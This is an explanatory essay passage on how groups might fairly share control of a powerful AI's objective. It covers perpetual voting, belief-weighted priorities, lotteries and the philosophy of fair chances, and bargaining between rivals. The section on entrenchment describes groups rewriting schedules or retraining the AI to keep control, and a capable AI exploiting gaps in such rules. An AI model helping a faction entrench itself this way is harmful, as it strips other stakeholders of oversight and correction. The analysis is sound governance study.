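If the AI faces a long series of separate decisions, people can vote on each one. Chandak, Goel and Peters point out in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) that a group with 51 per cent of the votes can then win every time. Perpetual voting, which Martin Lackner introduced in 2020, avoids this by changing people's voting weights according to how earlier votes turned out. It doesn't use chance, except perhaps to break ties.

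In each round, people mark the options they approve, and the option whose supporters have the highest total weight wins. Lackner and Maly (2021), in *Perpetual Voting*, compare several ways to set the weights, including these two:

- Perpetual PAV (short for proportional approval voting) gives each person a weight of 1/(w + 1), where w is the number of rounds in which they approved the winner.
- Perpetual Consensus starts everyone with one point and uses the points as weights. After each round, the winning option's supporters pay one point for every person in the whole population, dividing the cost equally among themselves. Then everyone receives one point. (People whose points fall to zero or below don't count until they recover.)

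Here are five rounds in which sixty people always approve only A and forty always approve only B.

| Round | Perpetual PAV: A | Perpetual PAV: B | Winner | Perpetual Consensus: A | Perpetual Consensus: B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | A | 60 | 40 | A |
| 2 | 30 | 40 | B | 20 | 80 | B |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | A | 80 | 20 | A |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | A (tie-break) | 40 | 60 | B |
| 5 | 15 | 20 | B | 100 | 0 | A |

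Under both rules, A wins three times and B twice. If all hundred people also approved C, C would win every round.

Each group's share of the decisions depends on the rule for updating weights. Another rule adds one to a person's weight after each loss and resets it to one after a win. In this example, A and B would alternate, and the smaller group would get half the decisions.

A less obvious weakness of Perpetual PAV is that anyone who controls the agenda could weaken the minority by adding uncontroversial questions. If the groups first make ten unanimous decisions, each person's weight falls to 1/11, and the larger group then wins the next six disputed rounds. Perpetual Consensus avoids this because everyone loses one point for a unanimous decision and gets one back.

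Lackner and Maly also consider letting each person decide in turn. With a hundred people, nobody would wait more than a hundred rounds for a result they approve, which is the best possible guarantee of this kind. But they call the method unacceptable because it ignores everyone else's ballot in each round.

Chandak and colleagues examined guarantees for groups that agree only some of the time. If 40 per cent of the people share an approved option in half the rounds, a rule called Sequential Phragmén guarantees that at least one of them, possibly a different person each time, approves the result in about 20 per cent of all rounds. It does this without knowing future votes. A rule that can see all the votes in advance can guarantee that a single member of the group approves that many results.

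They also tested such rules on data from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. They trained a model of each country's preferences and let the models vote on new cases. When the countries disagreed enough for the method to matter, voting produced more equal results than training one model on everyone's answers.

No rule can prevent frequent disappointment if people always disagree. If one person only ever wants pizza and another only wants curry, one of them must be disappointed at least half the time. Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer (2025), in *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting*, proved that when such conflicts are rare, a suitable rule can make each person's share of disappointments as small as one likes over a long enough series of decisions. Majority voting can't guarantee this. If one person always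 wants x, a new pair of people wants y each week, and everyone else accepts either, y wins by one vote every week and the same person always loses, although choosing x every time would disappoint each of the others at most once.

Perpetual voting gives people a reason to hide what they like. If the smaller group in the compromise profile stops approving C, B wins two rounds in five. If C wins the other three, the smaller group's average utility rises from 0.90 to 0.94, while the larger group's falls from 0.90 to 0.54. It may be possible to limit such behaviour. *Online Temporal Voting* (2026) shows that a weaker form of strategyproofness is achievable when votes arrive one at a time, and that a fully strategyproof rule can approach fairness as the number of decisions grows.

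These rules also count every win equally, so a group could win forty trivial decisions and lose the one it cares about. Storable votes, a method that Lackner and Maly mention, let people save votes for decisions that matter more to them. This can help a minority, but people have to guess which decisions are coming and how others will use their votes.

### One fixed rule for every decision

Some designers may want an AI whose priorities never change, so that people can inspect them in advance. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) asked whether a fixed rule can still give each group its share. Their AI ranks items by a weighted sum of features, and each group has its own preferred weights.

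Averaging the weights can leave a minority with nothing. If two groups want exactly opposite weights, a 60:40 average points in the larger group's direction, so the AI ranks every pair of items as that group would.

The solution is to treat each list of weights as a direction in space and use the angular mean, which is the direction with the smallest squared angle to people's preferred directions, averaged over everyone. Here the two groups' directions are opposite, or 180 degrees apart, so the angular mean is 72 degrees from the larger group's direction and 108 degrees from the smaller group's. If differences between items are equally likely to point in any direction, the AI agrees with a group on a share of pairs equal to 1 minus the angle divided by 180, which is exactly 60 per cent for the larger group and 40 per cent for the smaller.

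Baharav and colleagues proved that under this assumption, the angular mean gives every group at least its proportional share of agreement in the long run. No fixed rule of this kind can guarantee that share within every batch of items, but the shortfall shrinks quickly as batches get larger. On three real datasets, people's preferences were similar enough for every method to work. When the researchers selected people who disagreed more, the angular mean did much better than the ordinary average, and a rule that could adjust to each batch did better still.

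But agreeing with a group on 40 per cent of pairs may give it much less than 40 per cent of what it wants. In the example with opposite groups, the angular mean puts most of its weight on a feature that neither group cares about. The smaller group therefore tends to win when the items barely differ on the disputed features, and to lose when they differ a lot.

### When the groups have different beliefs

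So far, each group's influence has depended on its size or its past wins. If the groups also disagree about facts, they may want influence to depend on who turns out to be right.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake between them. The whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half is worth 20, and none is worth 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. A fair draw for the whole cake would be worth 15 to each, and splitting it equally would be worth 20. But if the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

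In effect, they have made a bet. Critch proved that when people have different beliefs, an AI's plan is Pareto efficient, judged by each person's own beliefs beforehand, only if it settles bets like this. The AI has to do two things:

1. Use each person's own beliefs to judge how well an action would serve that person.
2. Multiply each person's starting priority by the probability they gave to what the AI has observed since.

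Suppose two groups start with equal priority, and the AI observes something to which the first group had given a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2. Multiplying each group's priority by its probability gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the new priorities are 4 to 1. A second such observation makes the ratio 16 to 1, and after five it is 1,024 to 1.

One group can therefore end up with nearly all the priority even if it is only somewhat better at predicting. If it gives each of ten events a 0.8 chance, the other group again gives each a 0.2 chance, and eight of them happen, the ratio is 4⁸ / 4², or 4,096 to 1. A group that gave no chance to something that happens loses all its priority permanently.

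A group's priority isn't the same as its share of resources. If two groups have priorities of 4 to 1 and each values its share at the square root of that share, the AI maximises 4√s + √(1 − s), where s is the first group's share, and gives that group 94 per cent. If each group's value is instead proportional to its resources, the AI gives everything to the group with the higher priority.

Both sides can accept this beforehand because each expects its own predictions to be more accurate. But the resulting plan rewards good forecasting, which has little to do with whose values deserve weight. A community with less access to information could lose its influence over an AI for that reason alone.

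In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), Desai, Critch and Russell tested the idea in a simple grid world with two goals, one for each principal (a person the AI serves). Principal 1 believed that the AI's moves always worked, while Principal 2 believed that each move had a 20 per cent chance of failing and sending the AI somewhere else.

In a run where moves always worked, the AI first headed for Principal 2's goal. Each success was 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as likely under Principal 1's beliefs as under Principal 2's, so eight in a row multiplied Principal 1's relative priority by about 6. The AI then turned towards Principal 1's goal. In a second run, moves could fail, and the first one did. Principal 1 had thought this impossible, so their priority fell to zero at once.

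The researchers also estimated how the losing side would judge its prospects during each run. In the first run, Principal 2 expected to do well until the AI turned, and then their expectations fell sharply. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a principal who sees that they have lost may be tempted to stop cooperating, and the experiment, though tiny, illustrates this problem. Critch and Russell (2017) likewise say in *Servant of Many Masters* that such agreements could make negotiations more successful if people remain willing to uphold them after the bets are settled.

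The theorem assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree, so it doesn't cover cases where one side has evidence that the other would want to see. It also doesn't determine the starting priorities, since even an AI that serves only one person is efficient. Critch notes that people could gain by misreporting their beliefs or values. A designer could guarantee each group a minimum share whatever the AI observes, but this would rule out some bets that both groups want to make.

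### Entrenchment, and how to limit it

The main danger of taking turns is that whoever has control first can use it to keep control. A group that believes in its objective has a good reason to do so, since giving up control means letting the AI pursue something the group considers worse. The group could rewrite the schedule or retrain the AI. If the rules forbid that, it could sign long contracts, spend shared reserves, or put its supporters in charge of the next handover.

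Even a group that respects the schedule can make later turns worthless. If Tomasik's animal welfarists went first and removed the wild ecosystems, the ecologists would have nothing left to preserve when their turn came.

Suppose the larger group goes first and has a 25 per cent chance of making its control permanent. Its expected share rises from 60 to 70 per cent, and the smaller group's falls from 40 to 30. The designer could draw lots for the first turn, with chances of 60 and 40 per cent. If both groups are equally able to entrench themselves, this restores the expected shares to 60 and 40 per cent, but the standard deviation of each group's share is about 0.25 instead of zero. If entrenchment is certain, taking turns has the same result as a single draw.

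One safeguard is to stop the group in control from changing the schedule, the list of stakeholders or the AI's training without the other groups' consent. This blocks the most obvious ways of keeping power, but nearly any large decision affects who will have power later, and a very capable AI working for the current group might find a way the rule doesn't cover. Shorter turns limit what a group can do before it has to hand over control, but they make long projects harder.

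Perpetual voting avoids handing the whole system to one group, but the voters could still approve something that destroys the voting procedure, so the designer would have to keep some decisions off the agenda. If a single AI serves several groups under an agreed plan, no group needs to take control. This works only if the AI keeps following the plan and the groups let it. Critch and Russell leave to future work the case where people keep some active control over the AI.

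Dividing resources at the start removes the need for handovers. Tomasik thinks this would be easiest on a cosmic scale before anyone sends probes to settle other star systems. Each group could receive its own territory. Alternatively, every probe could carry the same agreed mixture of values, which would prevent groups from cheating by settling more than their share.

Separate territories would be hard to monitor, because a group could destroy the inspectors that others sent. Tomasik suggests keeping a balance of groups in every region so they can check one another locally. One group could still eliminate the others in some region, and distant regions might be unable to find out or intervene. He also doubts that very complex AI systems could keep the same goals for billions of years.

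Even if everyone respects the division, the shares may change over time. Forethought points out that people who save and invest more will own a growing share of the wealth, which could favour patient groups over those that spend now. A designer could prevent this by redividing everything periodically, but would then need an authority strong enough to take resources from the richest group, and that authority could entrench itself too.

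## Judging whether a single irreversible draw is fair

When groups can't divide control of an AI and can't trust each other to take turns, a single draw may be the only method that gives each of them some chance of getting the objective they want. Philosophers and economists have mostly discussed the fairness of such draws for smaller prizes, such as one donated kidney that two patients need equally. Many people feel that the doctor should toss a coin. This intuition is hard to explain, and some of the explanations fail when the prize is an AI's objective.

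### Harsanyi's theorem and Diamond's objection

The coin toss is a problem for a famous defence of utilitarianism. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, started from assumptions that don't mention adding up people's utilities. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, lists them:

1. Each person's preferences over lotteries follow expected utility.
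2. Social welfare depends only on people's expected utilities, and rises when any of them rises.
3. Society's preferences over lotteries follow expected utility too.

Harsanyi proved that social welfare must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities. If a fair coin flip decides between two outcomes, each person's expected utility is the average of their utilities in the two outcomes, and social welfare is the average of its values in them. So averaging people's utilities also averages social welfare, and the same holds for weighted averages when the odds are unequal. Only a weighted sum (perhaps plus a constant) behaves this way.

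Suppose Ann and Ben are the two patients, and the kidney is worth 1 to whoever gets it. With equal weights, giving it to Ann scores 1 + 0 = 1, giving it to Ben scores 0 + 1 = 1, and tossing a coin scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Harsanyi's sum therefore ranks all three equally. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected that the coin is better than giving the kidney to Ann, because it gives Ben a "fair shake".

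This preference conflicts with independence, which is part of the assumption that society's preferences follow expected utility. If society is indifferent between two outcomes, independence requires that replacing one with the other in a lottery make the lottery no better or worse. The coin gives the kidney to Ann on heads and to Ben on tails. Replacing Ben with Ann on tails gives Ann the kidney for certain. Anyone who is indifferent between Ann and Ben getting the kidney, but thinks the coin is better than giving it to Ann for certain, must therefore reject independence.

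| Option | Heads | Tails | Ann's chance | Ben's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ann | Ann | Ann | 1 | 0 |
| Give it to Ben | Ben | Ben | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | Ann | Ben | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson use a similar comparison to explain the disagreement. Someone who looks only at who gets the kidney on heads and on tails has no reason to favour the coin. Someone who looks at each patient's chances does have a reason, if a 50% chance of getting the kidney is worth more than half as much as the certainty of getting it. For example, if a chance p has a value of √p, the coin scores √0.5 + √0.5 ≈ 1.41, and giving the kidney directly to either patient scores 1.

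Some philosophers keep independence by describing outcomes in more detail, so that "Ann gets the kidney after a fair toss" is a better outcome than "Ann gets the kidney because the doctor chose her". This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't explain what makes the toss fair.

Mongin and Pivato (2018) point out that Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't extend well from settings where the probabilities are given to ones where people form their own. This matters for AI because people will disagree about what an AI with a given objective would do, even though the probabilities in the draw are public.

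### The parent who tosses only once

In 1989 the economist Mark Machina defended preferences like Diamond's with a story about a parent who has one treat and two children. The parent would be equally happy for either child to have it, but prefers to toss a coin. The daughter wins. The son then points out that the parent preferred a coin toss to giving his sister the treat for certain, so the parent should toss again. A parent who accepted this argument would have to toss again after every toss, and neither child would ever get the treat.

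Machina replied that the son has had his chance, and the parent can take that into account. The objection he was answering assumes that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. This is independence applied over time, so someone who already rejects independence has no reason to accept it. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) called Machina's reply compelling. Bradley and Stefánsson likewise argue that someone who values chances for their own sake can rationally care about a chance that has passed.

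The story also shows that a draw is fair only if somebody will treat the result as final. Henning (2015), in *From Choice to Chance?*, notes that a coin toss gives you a half chance of a good only if the result settles who gets it. Suppose an AI developer announces a 60:40 draw between A and B, but would secretly repeat it once if B won. B would have to win twice, so its real chance would be 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent.

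People in experiments often don't behave like Machina's parent. Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2018), in *When Fair Isn't Fair*, found that participants most commonly chose the option that was fair ex ante, then switched to the one that was fair ex post when they could choose again. Tests of whether participants wanted to commit themselves and how they planned ahead suggested that people would not have wanted to prevent most of these switches. Some people may therefore support an irreversible draw beforehand while expecting a chance to even things out later.

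### Fair chances or fair results

In *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, Fudenberg and Levine (2010) proved that combining these two kinds of fairness requires giving something up. They study one person's preferences about money for herself and somebody else, but a designer choosing for a group faces the same conflict.

Suppose Ann slightly prefers 8 for herself and 5 for Ben to 7 each. Now suppose her choice between these takes effect only if a coin lands tails. If it lands heads, Ann gets 1,000 and Ben gets nothing. Ann might then prefer 7 each on tails, because Ben does so badly on heads. Independence rules out even this mild concern for fair chances, because what happens on heads is the same whichever option she chooses.

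If we drop independence and judge lotteries by each person's expected utility, as the square-root formula does, we ignore whether the results are fair. For example, one coin flip might decide whether Ann or Ben gets a kidney, while another decides whether both or neither get one. Each person has a half chance of a kidney under either flip, but someone who dislikes unequal results will prefer the second.

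The table shows each lottery's score on four measures. The third measure takes the total utility in each outcome, subtracts half the gap between Ann's and Ben's utilities, and averages the results over the outcomes.

| Measure | Give it to Ann | One of them, by coin | Both or neither, by coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of expected utilities | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of square roots of expected utilities | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
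| Average of total minus half the gap | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The last two measures added together | 1.5 | 1.91 | 2.41 |

Only the last measure gives a higher score both for fair chances and for fair results, but using it means we can no longer judge Ann's gambles separately from Ben's. Ann has the same chance of winning whether she wins on heads or on tails, but which is better depends on whether Ben wins on heads or on tails.

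For an AI, the "both or neither" coin could be an ambitious shared objective with an even chance of working for everyone or for nobody. A draw between two partisan objectives might give everybody the same chances. A designer has a reason to prefer the shared objective if they care about how things turn out, but not if they care only about chances.

### Three reasons to toss a coin

The philosopher John Broome explains the fairness of lotteries through claims. A person has a claim to a good when there is a reason, owed to that person, to give it to them. Fairness requires satisfying equal claims equally, even if none is satisfied in full. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, the only perfectly fair option is to give it to neither. That would waste a life, so other moral reasons outweigh perfect fairness. Once the doctor decides to use the kidney, tossing a coin treats the patients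 equally only in their chances, since just one of them gets it.

Broome wrote that a chance gives each person a "surrogate satisfaction" of their claim. Henning takes this to mean that a chance is itself a partial benefit, and rejects the idea. Suppose a rescuer can either toss a coin between you and another person, or save whichever of you is already named on a piece of paper. You think it slightly more likely than not that the name is yours. If you only want to survive, you should hope that the rescuer uses the paper. But if a fair chance were a benefit in addition to the prospect of survival, you might have to prefer the coin, even though it makes your survival less likely.

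Piller replies that this misreads Broome, who argues that an equal chance matters as one way of treating people equally, whether or not the chance is worth having. This seems a good answer to Henning's example, though it still needs a reason why equal treatment should extend to chances.

On Piller's reading, the perfectly fair result in a dispute over an AI's objective may be to build no such AI. Two rival states might even prefer that to a draw that gives each an equal chance of having it. Whether the draw is better then depends on how much everyone would lose without the AI.

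Other philosophers defend lotteries because they keep bad reasons out of a decision. A doctor who tosses a coin can't favour the patient she likes better. Henning objects that unequal lotteries can also keep bad reasons out. The doctor could pick a random day of the year and choose the patient whose birthday comes soonest after it. If one birthday is a week before the other, the chances are very unequal, but the doctor's prejudices still have no effect. Prejudice can still enter before the lottery, when someone judges whether the claims are equal.

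Spiekermann (2022), in *Good reasons for losers*, adds that choosing to hold a lottery can be partial. If the good would otherwise go to one person, someone who favours the other has a bad reason to want a lottery. A developer who replaces majority rule with a 60:40 draw similarly helps the smaller group. Randomness prevents favouritism in the draw, but not in deciding to hold one or in choosing the options and weights.

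Henning allows that public institutions may have a duty to show that they are impartial, but thinks quotas do this better than coin tosses. With a quota, an agency that makes many decisions could ensure that men and women win equally often. This argument is much weaker against a draw over an AI's objective, because a quota is no help with a single permanent decision and a public draw can show that nobody picked the winner.

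The third defence relies on consent. If two people with equal claims to a car agree to toss a coin for it, the loser no longer has an equal claim. Patients and castaways often can't agree beforehand, so this defence has to rely on what they ought to agree to. The philosopher David Estlund has argued that a person's refusal to consent can be void if they had a duty to consent. Henning answers that a duty to accept a lottery would presumably come from some reason to hold one, and the defence was supposed to supply that reason.

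A developer can ask many of the people who will share an AI, so actual consent is more realistic here than in a rescue. But Henning points out that consent counts for little if people accept a 50% chance only because they fear unfair treatment without it. This applies to a group that agrees to a draw because the strongest developer would otherwise impose its own objective.

Spiekermann argues that a lottery should have fair probabilities and also let us honestly tell the loser that he could easily have won. In one of his examples, two fifty-year-olds compete for a good, and an official compares the numbers they drew in a lottery for university places decades ago. Neither remembers the numbers, so their chances look equal. But if the loser had drawn a winning number, he might have attended a different university and become a rather different person. A coin tossed today doesn't have this problem.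 For the same reason, a designer should draw the winner after the ballots are in, instead of reusing old registration numbers.

### Unequal claims and unequal numbers

When claims differ in strength, Broome recommends unequal chances. Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims*, writes the rule for one indivisible good as

chance of winning = strength of the person's claim / total strength of all claims.

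If Ann's claim is twice as strong as Ben's, her chance is 2/3 and his is 1/3. Broome argues that if two equally hungry people should each have a half chance of some food, making one of them very slightly less hungry shouldn't reduce that person's chance to zero.

*Dividing the indivisible* (Wintein and Heilmann, 2018) examines Brad Hooker's well-known counterexample to Broome's rule. Ann needs a medicine to save her life, and Bonny needs it to save her little finger. If Ann's claim is 999 times as strong, Broome's rule gives Bonny a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting the medicine, in which case Ann dies. Hooker sees nothing unfair in giving it to Ann without a lottery.

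Piller argues that Broome can agree. A lottery makes the procedure fairer to Bonny, but risks a far more unfair result. That risk outweighs the gain when one claim is much stronger, but not when the claims are nearly equal. This view is more plausible than favoring a lottery in every case, but somebody has to judge whether claims are nearly equal.

James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood object that nobody can calculate how much stronger one claim is than another. Sharadin replies that only the ratios matter, and that people accept proportional shares of grain despite the same difficulty. That saves Broome's theory, but it doesn't tell a designer how to compare a farmer's stake in an AI's objective with a doctor's, and whoever supplies the ratios also sets the probabilities.

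A separate problem arises when the groups differ in size. In the compromise profile without C, a hundred people have equal claims, but sixty want A and forty want B.

| Method | Larger group's chance | Smaller group's chance | Average number who get their way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 1 | 0 | 60 |
| Draw one person | 0.6 | 0.4 | 52 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 |

Broome's theory requires satisfying claims, which favours A because it satisfies more of them, and treating equal claims equally, which favours the fair coin. Random dictatorship falls between the two. It corresponds to the "individualist lottery" that Jens Timmermann proposed in 2004 for rescues, in which the rescuer draws one person to save and also saves anyone who can be saved along with them. Everyone has the same 1/100 chance of being drawn, but not the same chance of getting what they want. A designer who promises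 "equal chances" needs to say which kind of chance will be equal.

### When the prize is an AI's objective

People who lose a draw over an AI's objective may have to live under the winner's authority if the AI is powerful enough, unlike patients who lose a kidney lottery. Spiekermann distinguishes lotteries that allocate goods from social risks, in which some people bear losses so that others can gain. The AI draw is both, so it needs a justification for the harm it may do to losers as well as for the benefit it gives the winner.

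A patient has a claim to a kidney because they need it, but a person doesn't obviously have a claim to an AI that governs everyone else by that person's values. People more plausibly have a claim to an equal say, and a small chance of total control is a strange substitute for that. A guaranteed vote on each decision, or protection from the worst results, seems closer to what they could reasonably demand.

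Losers in everyday lotteries can often get something later. The parent in Machina's example can give the next treat to the son, and the person who loses the toss for the car can have it tomorrow. If the AI's objective is permanent, the losers can get something later only if the winning objective already provides for them.

Many of the people affected may not be included in the draw. Gerard Vong described a related problem, which *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries* (Le Blevennec, 2023) takes further. Two sailors, A and B, fall overboard and there is one buoy. B wins a fair draw, but before anyone throws the buoy, C and D fall in. A new equal draw among B, C and D would leave A and B with overall chances of 1/6 each, and C and D with 1/3 each, just because C and D fell in later. Broome suggested giving B a 1/2 chance in the second draw and C and D 1/4 each. Everyone then has a 1/4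 chance overall, and B still benefits from winning the first draw.

An irreversible draw is never repeated, so people born after it can't enter. To give them any chance, the designer has to reserve tickets for them in the original draw and appoint somebody to choose on their behalf. If a hundred living people are entered alongside nine hundred expected future people, the living hold only a tenth of the tickets, and whoever chooses for the future people largely decides the outcome. If the future people get no tickets, the living decide everything for them. Neither seems acceptable, which is a strong reason to keep the objective open to revision if that is possible.

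### A 1 per cent chance of disaster

Suppose 1 per cent of the tickets name an objective that would kill everyone. Majority rule would never select that objective, but under random dictatorship each of the world's roughly eight billion people would have a 1 per cent chance of dying from it, which amounts to about 80 million expected deaths.

The standards of fairness above give little reason to criticise the draw, since everyone faces the same risk and shares the same fate. The objection is that it is far too dangerous. Spiekermann's conditions for using a lottery allow for this objection, because they require fairness to outweigh every other moral reason. It is very hard to see how fairness could do so when the draw could cause an irreversible disaster.

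The people holding these tickets don't need to be malicious. They might sincerely choose an objective that sounds harmless but that a powerful AI would carry out in a catastrophic way. The chance of disaster includes every ticket whose holder has made such a mistake, so it could be well above the share of people who want to do harm. (Harmful aims also distort bargaining, even when nobody carries them out.)

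Drawing more often makes each group's share of decisions steadier, but it doesn't remove the risk of an irreversible disaster. If each of a hundred separate draws has a 1 per cent chance of causing one, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

The best protection against a disastrous draw is a floor, a minimum standard that every objective must meet before it can go on the ballot. If the designer fixes the list of admissible objectives before anyone votes, random dictatorship over that list is still strategyproof. If the list depends on the ballots, for example by excluding objectives that many people say they hate, people could exaggerate their dislike to remove a rival. The designer must also decide what counts as a disaster and predict what an AI with each objective would do. This gives power to whoever writes the floor, but without one, every participant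 has some chance of imposing an objective that the floor would have excluded.

### Chance, good reasons and lottery voting

A lottery that keeps prejudice from influencing a choice also keeps good arguments from influencing it. This matters a great deal if some people's values, or their beliefs about an AI, are mistaken, but not when two patients have equal claims, because then there is no good argument for choosing one over the other.

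In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund used the example of a coin toss to criticise the view that a fair procedure is all that makes a political decision legitimate. If that were true, a coin toss between two proposed laws would be as good as a vote, since the coin treats everyone equally. Most people think the vote is better. Estlund concluded that part of the vote's authority comes from a tendency to produce better decisions than chance would.

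Random dictatorship is not quite this coin, because people's ballots affect the probabilities and an option that nobody names can't win. But it uses their judgement inefficiently. Suppose one of two objectives really is better, and each of 101 people independently has a 60 per cent chance of recognising it. Estlund's coin picks the better objective half the time, a randomly drawn ballot does so 60 per cent of the time, and majority rule does so about 98 per cent of the time. (This is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem.)

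The majority's advantage over a drawn ballot disappears if people are more often wrong than right. If each person has a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority would choose correctly about 2 per cent of the time, while a drawn ballot would be correct 40 per cent of the time. The majority's advantage also shrinks if people make the same mistakes for the same reasons. And if two groups want different things, there may be no correct answer for the majority to find. The case for a draw is therefore strongest when the disagreement is about values and further discussion seems unlikely to change anyone's mind.

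The legal scholar Akhil Amar's 1984 defence of lottery voting, the name for random dictatorship in democratic theory, relies heavily on repeated draws. He proposed electing legislators by drawing one ballot in each district. Every vote would have an equal chance of being decisive, and minorities would win seats without special rules. A party with 40 per cent support in each of 435 districts would have about a 95 per cent chance of winning between 35 and 45 per cent of the seats. The legislators could then debate and compromise.

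The philosopher Ben Saunders argued in 2010 that political equality doesn't require majority rule. Lottery voting gives everyone an equal chance to decide, so a permanent minority of 40 per cent would win about four decisions in ten instead of losing all of them.

A single permanent draw still gives everyone an equal chance of being decisive, but it loses most of the other benefits. The minority gets either everything or nothing, no legislature represents both sides, and the losers can't try again at the next election. Amar and Saunders show that drawing a ballot can be democratic, but their arguments support many draws much better than they support one.

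### Checks before holding the draw

These arguments suggest five checks, in this order:

1. The claims should be roughly equal. The designer should ask whether the decision would affect some people much more than others, and let someone outside the competing groups review the answer. If one group has its survival at stake and another has a mild preference, the first group needs direct protection, because a slightly larger chance of winning could still leave it with nothing.
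2. No compromise should be acceptable to everyone. The designer can first publish the probabilities, then ask people whether they would prefer a particular compromise to the draw. In the compromise profile, everyone would choose C over the draw, so there is no reason to hold it. In a large population somebody will probably refuse, and the designer has to decide beforehand how many refusals to allow.
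3. There should be no good way to divide control. Separate resources or decisions may work, as may seats on a body that supervises the AI. Wintein and Heilmann point out that the methods countries use to allocate parliamentary seats can share out several indivisible units without a lottery.
4. Every objective on the ballot should meet the floor. The designer should publish the standard before voting begins and test what an AI would do with each objective, including objectives that sound harmless. If nobody can tell whether an objective meets the standard, it should stay off the ballot.
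5. Everyone affected should have representation. This includes children, future people and anyone else who can't vote, with a public explanation of who chooses for them and how many tickets they have.

If a draw fails any of the first three checks, a better option is available. If it fails either of the last two, it shouldn't go ahead yet, even if there is no alternative. The floor also has to apply to compromises and to any share of control, since people can agree on something disastrous without a lottery.

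Few disputes over an AI's objective are likely to pass all five. The compromise profile without C might pass, if control is indivisible, A and B are both safe, and the hundred people are the only ones affected. But even then, choosing A would satisfy eight more people on average than drawing one person to decide. Anyone who chooses the draw must think a 40 per cent chance for the smaller group is worth that loss.

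## Making the draw hold: participation, trust and public acceptance

A fair draw to set an AI's objective can still fail if a powerful group refuses to enter it, people suspect that somebody rigged it, or the losers fight the result.

### What a strong party needs from its ticket

A group that could try to impose its own objective has no reason to enter a draw that is worth less to it than going alone. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, worked out what such a party should accept when it can either bargain or fight. Give the party's own objective a value of 1 and its rival's a value of 0. Suppose the party has a 50 per cent chance of prevailing in a conflict that would cost it 0.2, win or lose. Going alone is then worth

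0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.2 = 0.3,

so the party should refuse any ticket worth less than 0.3. If its rival faces the same odds and costs, any draw that gives each side at least a 30 per cent chance is good enough for both. The same sum works for a race to build a competing AI, if we count the money spent and the accidents risked as costs.

The value of a ticket also depends on how much the party holding it values the objectives others would set if they won. If the party values its own objective at 1, one other at 0.5 and the rest at 0, a 20 per cent chance of each of the first two makes the ticket worth 0.3.

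If two parties agree on each side's odds of winning a conflict, some division of the lottery tickets satisfies both. A party that would win with probability p, but suffer a loss of c from fighting, needs at least a p − c share of the tickets. Its rival needs at least 1 − p minus its own loss. These shares add up to less than one whenever fighting would cause any loss.

But a division that both groups accept may not be fair. Suppose the forty people in the smaller group of the compromise profile own most of the computing power, and A and B are the only options. In a conflict, they would have a 75 per cent chance of prevailing, but the conflict itself would reduce each group's utility by 0.2. They would therefore need a lottery worth 0.55 to them, and equal weights give them only 0.40. Conflict is worth just 0.05 to the larger group, so it would accept much less than its 0.60. The designer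 could give the smaller group a weight of 0.55, and both groups would join. The rule would still be strategyproof, but these weights reward power, and a group that expects them has a reason to build up its strength before the talks begin.

The designer could instead make it harder for the smaller group to go alone. If laws or controls on computer chips raised that group's cost of doing so to 0.35, it would accept the 0.40 it gets under equal weights. This seems much better when somebody has the authority to impose such measures.

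Overconfidence can rule out every draw. If two rivals could fight over a prize worth 1, and fighting would leave each of them 0.2 worse off whether they won or lost, a rival who is sure of winning would demand a lottery ticket worth at least 0.8. When both are sure, no draw can satisfy them, because their tickets can't be worth more than 1 in total. If each put their chance of winning at 70 per cent, they would only just accept a fair coin toss, and at 75 per cent they would both refuse it.

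Fearon argues that the rivals don't simply share information and correct their estimates, because each knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and each can get a better deal by exaggerating. He adds that analysts with identical information may still disagree about how a new technology will affect a war. Both problems could be severe for AI, since companies keep their strongest models and methods secret and nobody has fought over a decisive AI before.

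### Why rivals seldom draw lots

Fearon suggested that rivals could in principle settle a dispute over an indivisible issue by random allocation or taking turns. Mafia families have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to share out construction contracts. States rarely do anything similar. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and Fearon doubts that it occurred to anyone to let the candidates alternate. Alternating would have broken too many conventions for either country's public to accept. He concluded that domestic politics, rather than the nature of the issues, usually makes them indivisible.

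Powell (2006) offered a different explanation in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Suppose two states have equal chances in a war that would destroy 40 per cent of the prize's value. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to each. A coin toss gives each the same chance of winning and destroys nothing, so it is worth 0.5. Even leaders who love gambling, and so might refuse half the prize, have no reason to refuse a toss that offers the same odds as war without the destruction.

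A better deal than war therefore always exists in Powell's model, even if nobody can divide the prize. The obstacle is that neither side can trust the other to accept losing the draw. Powell compares the draw to arbitration, which saves both sides the cost of a trial only if the loser can't go to court afterwards.

### A lottery that went wrong

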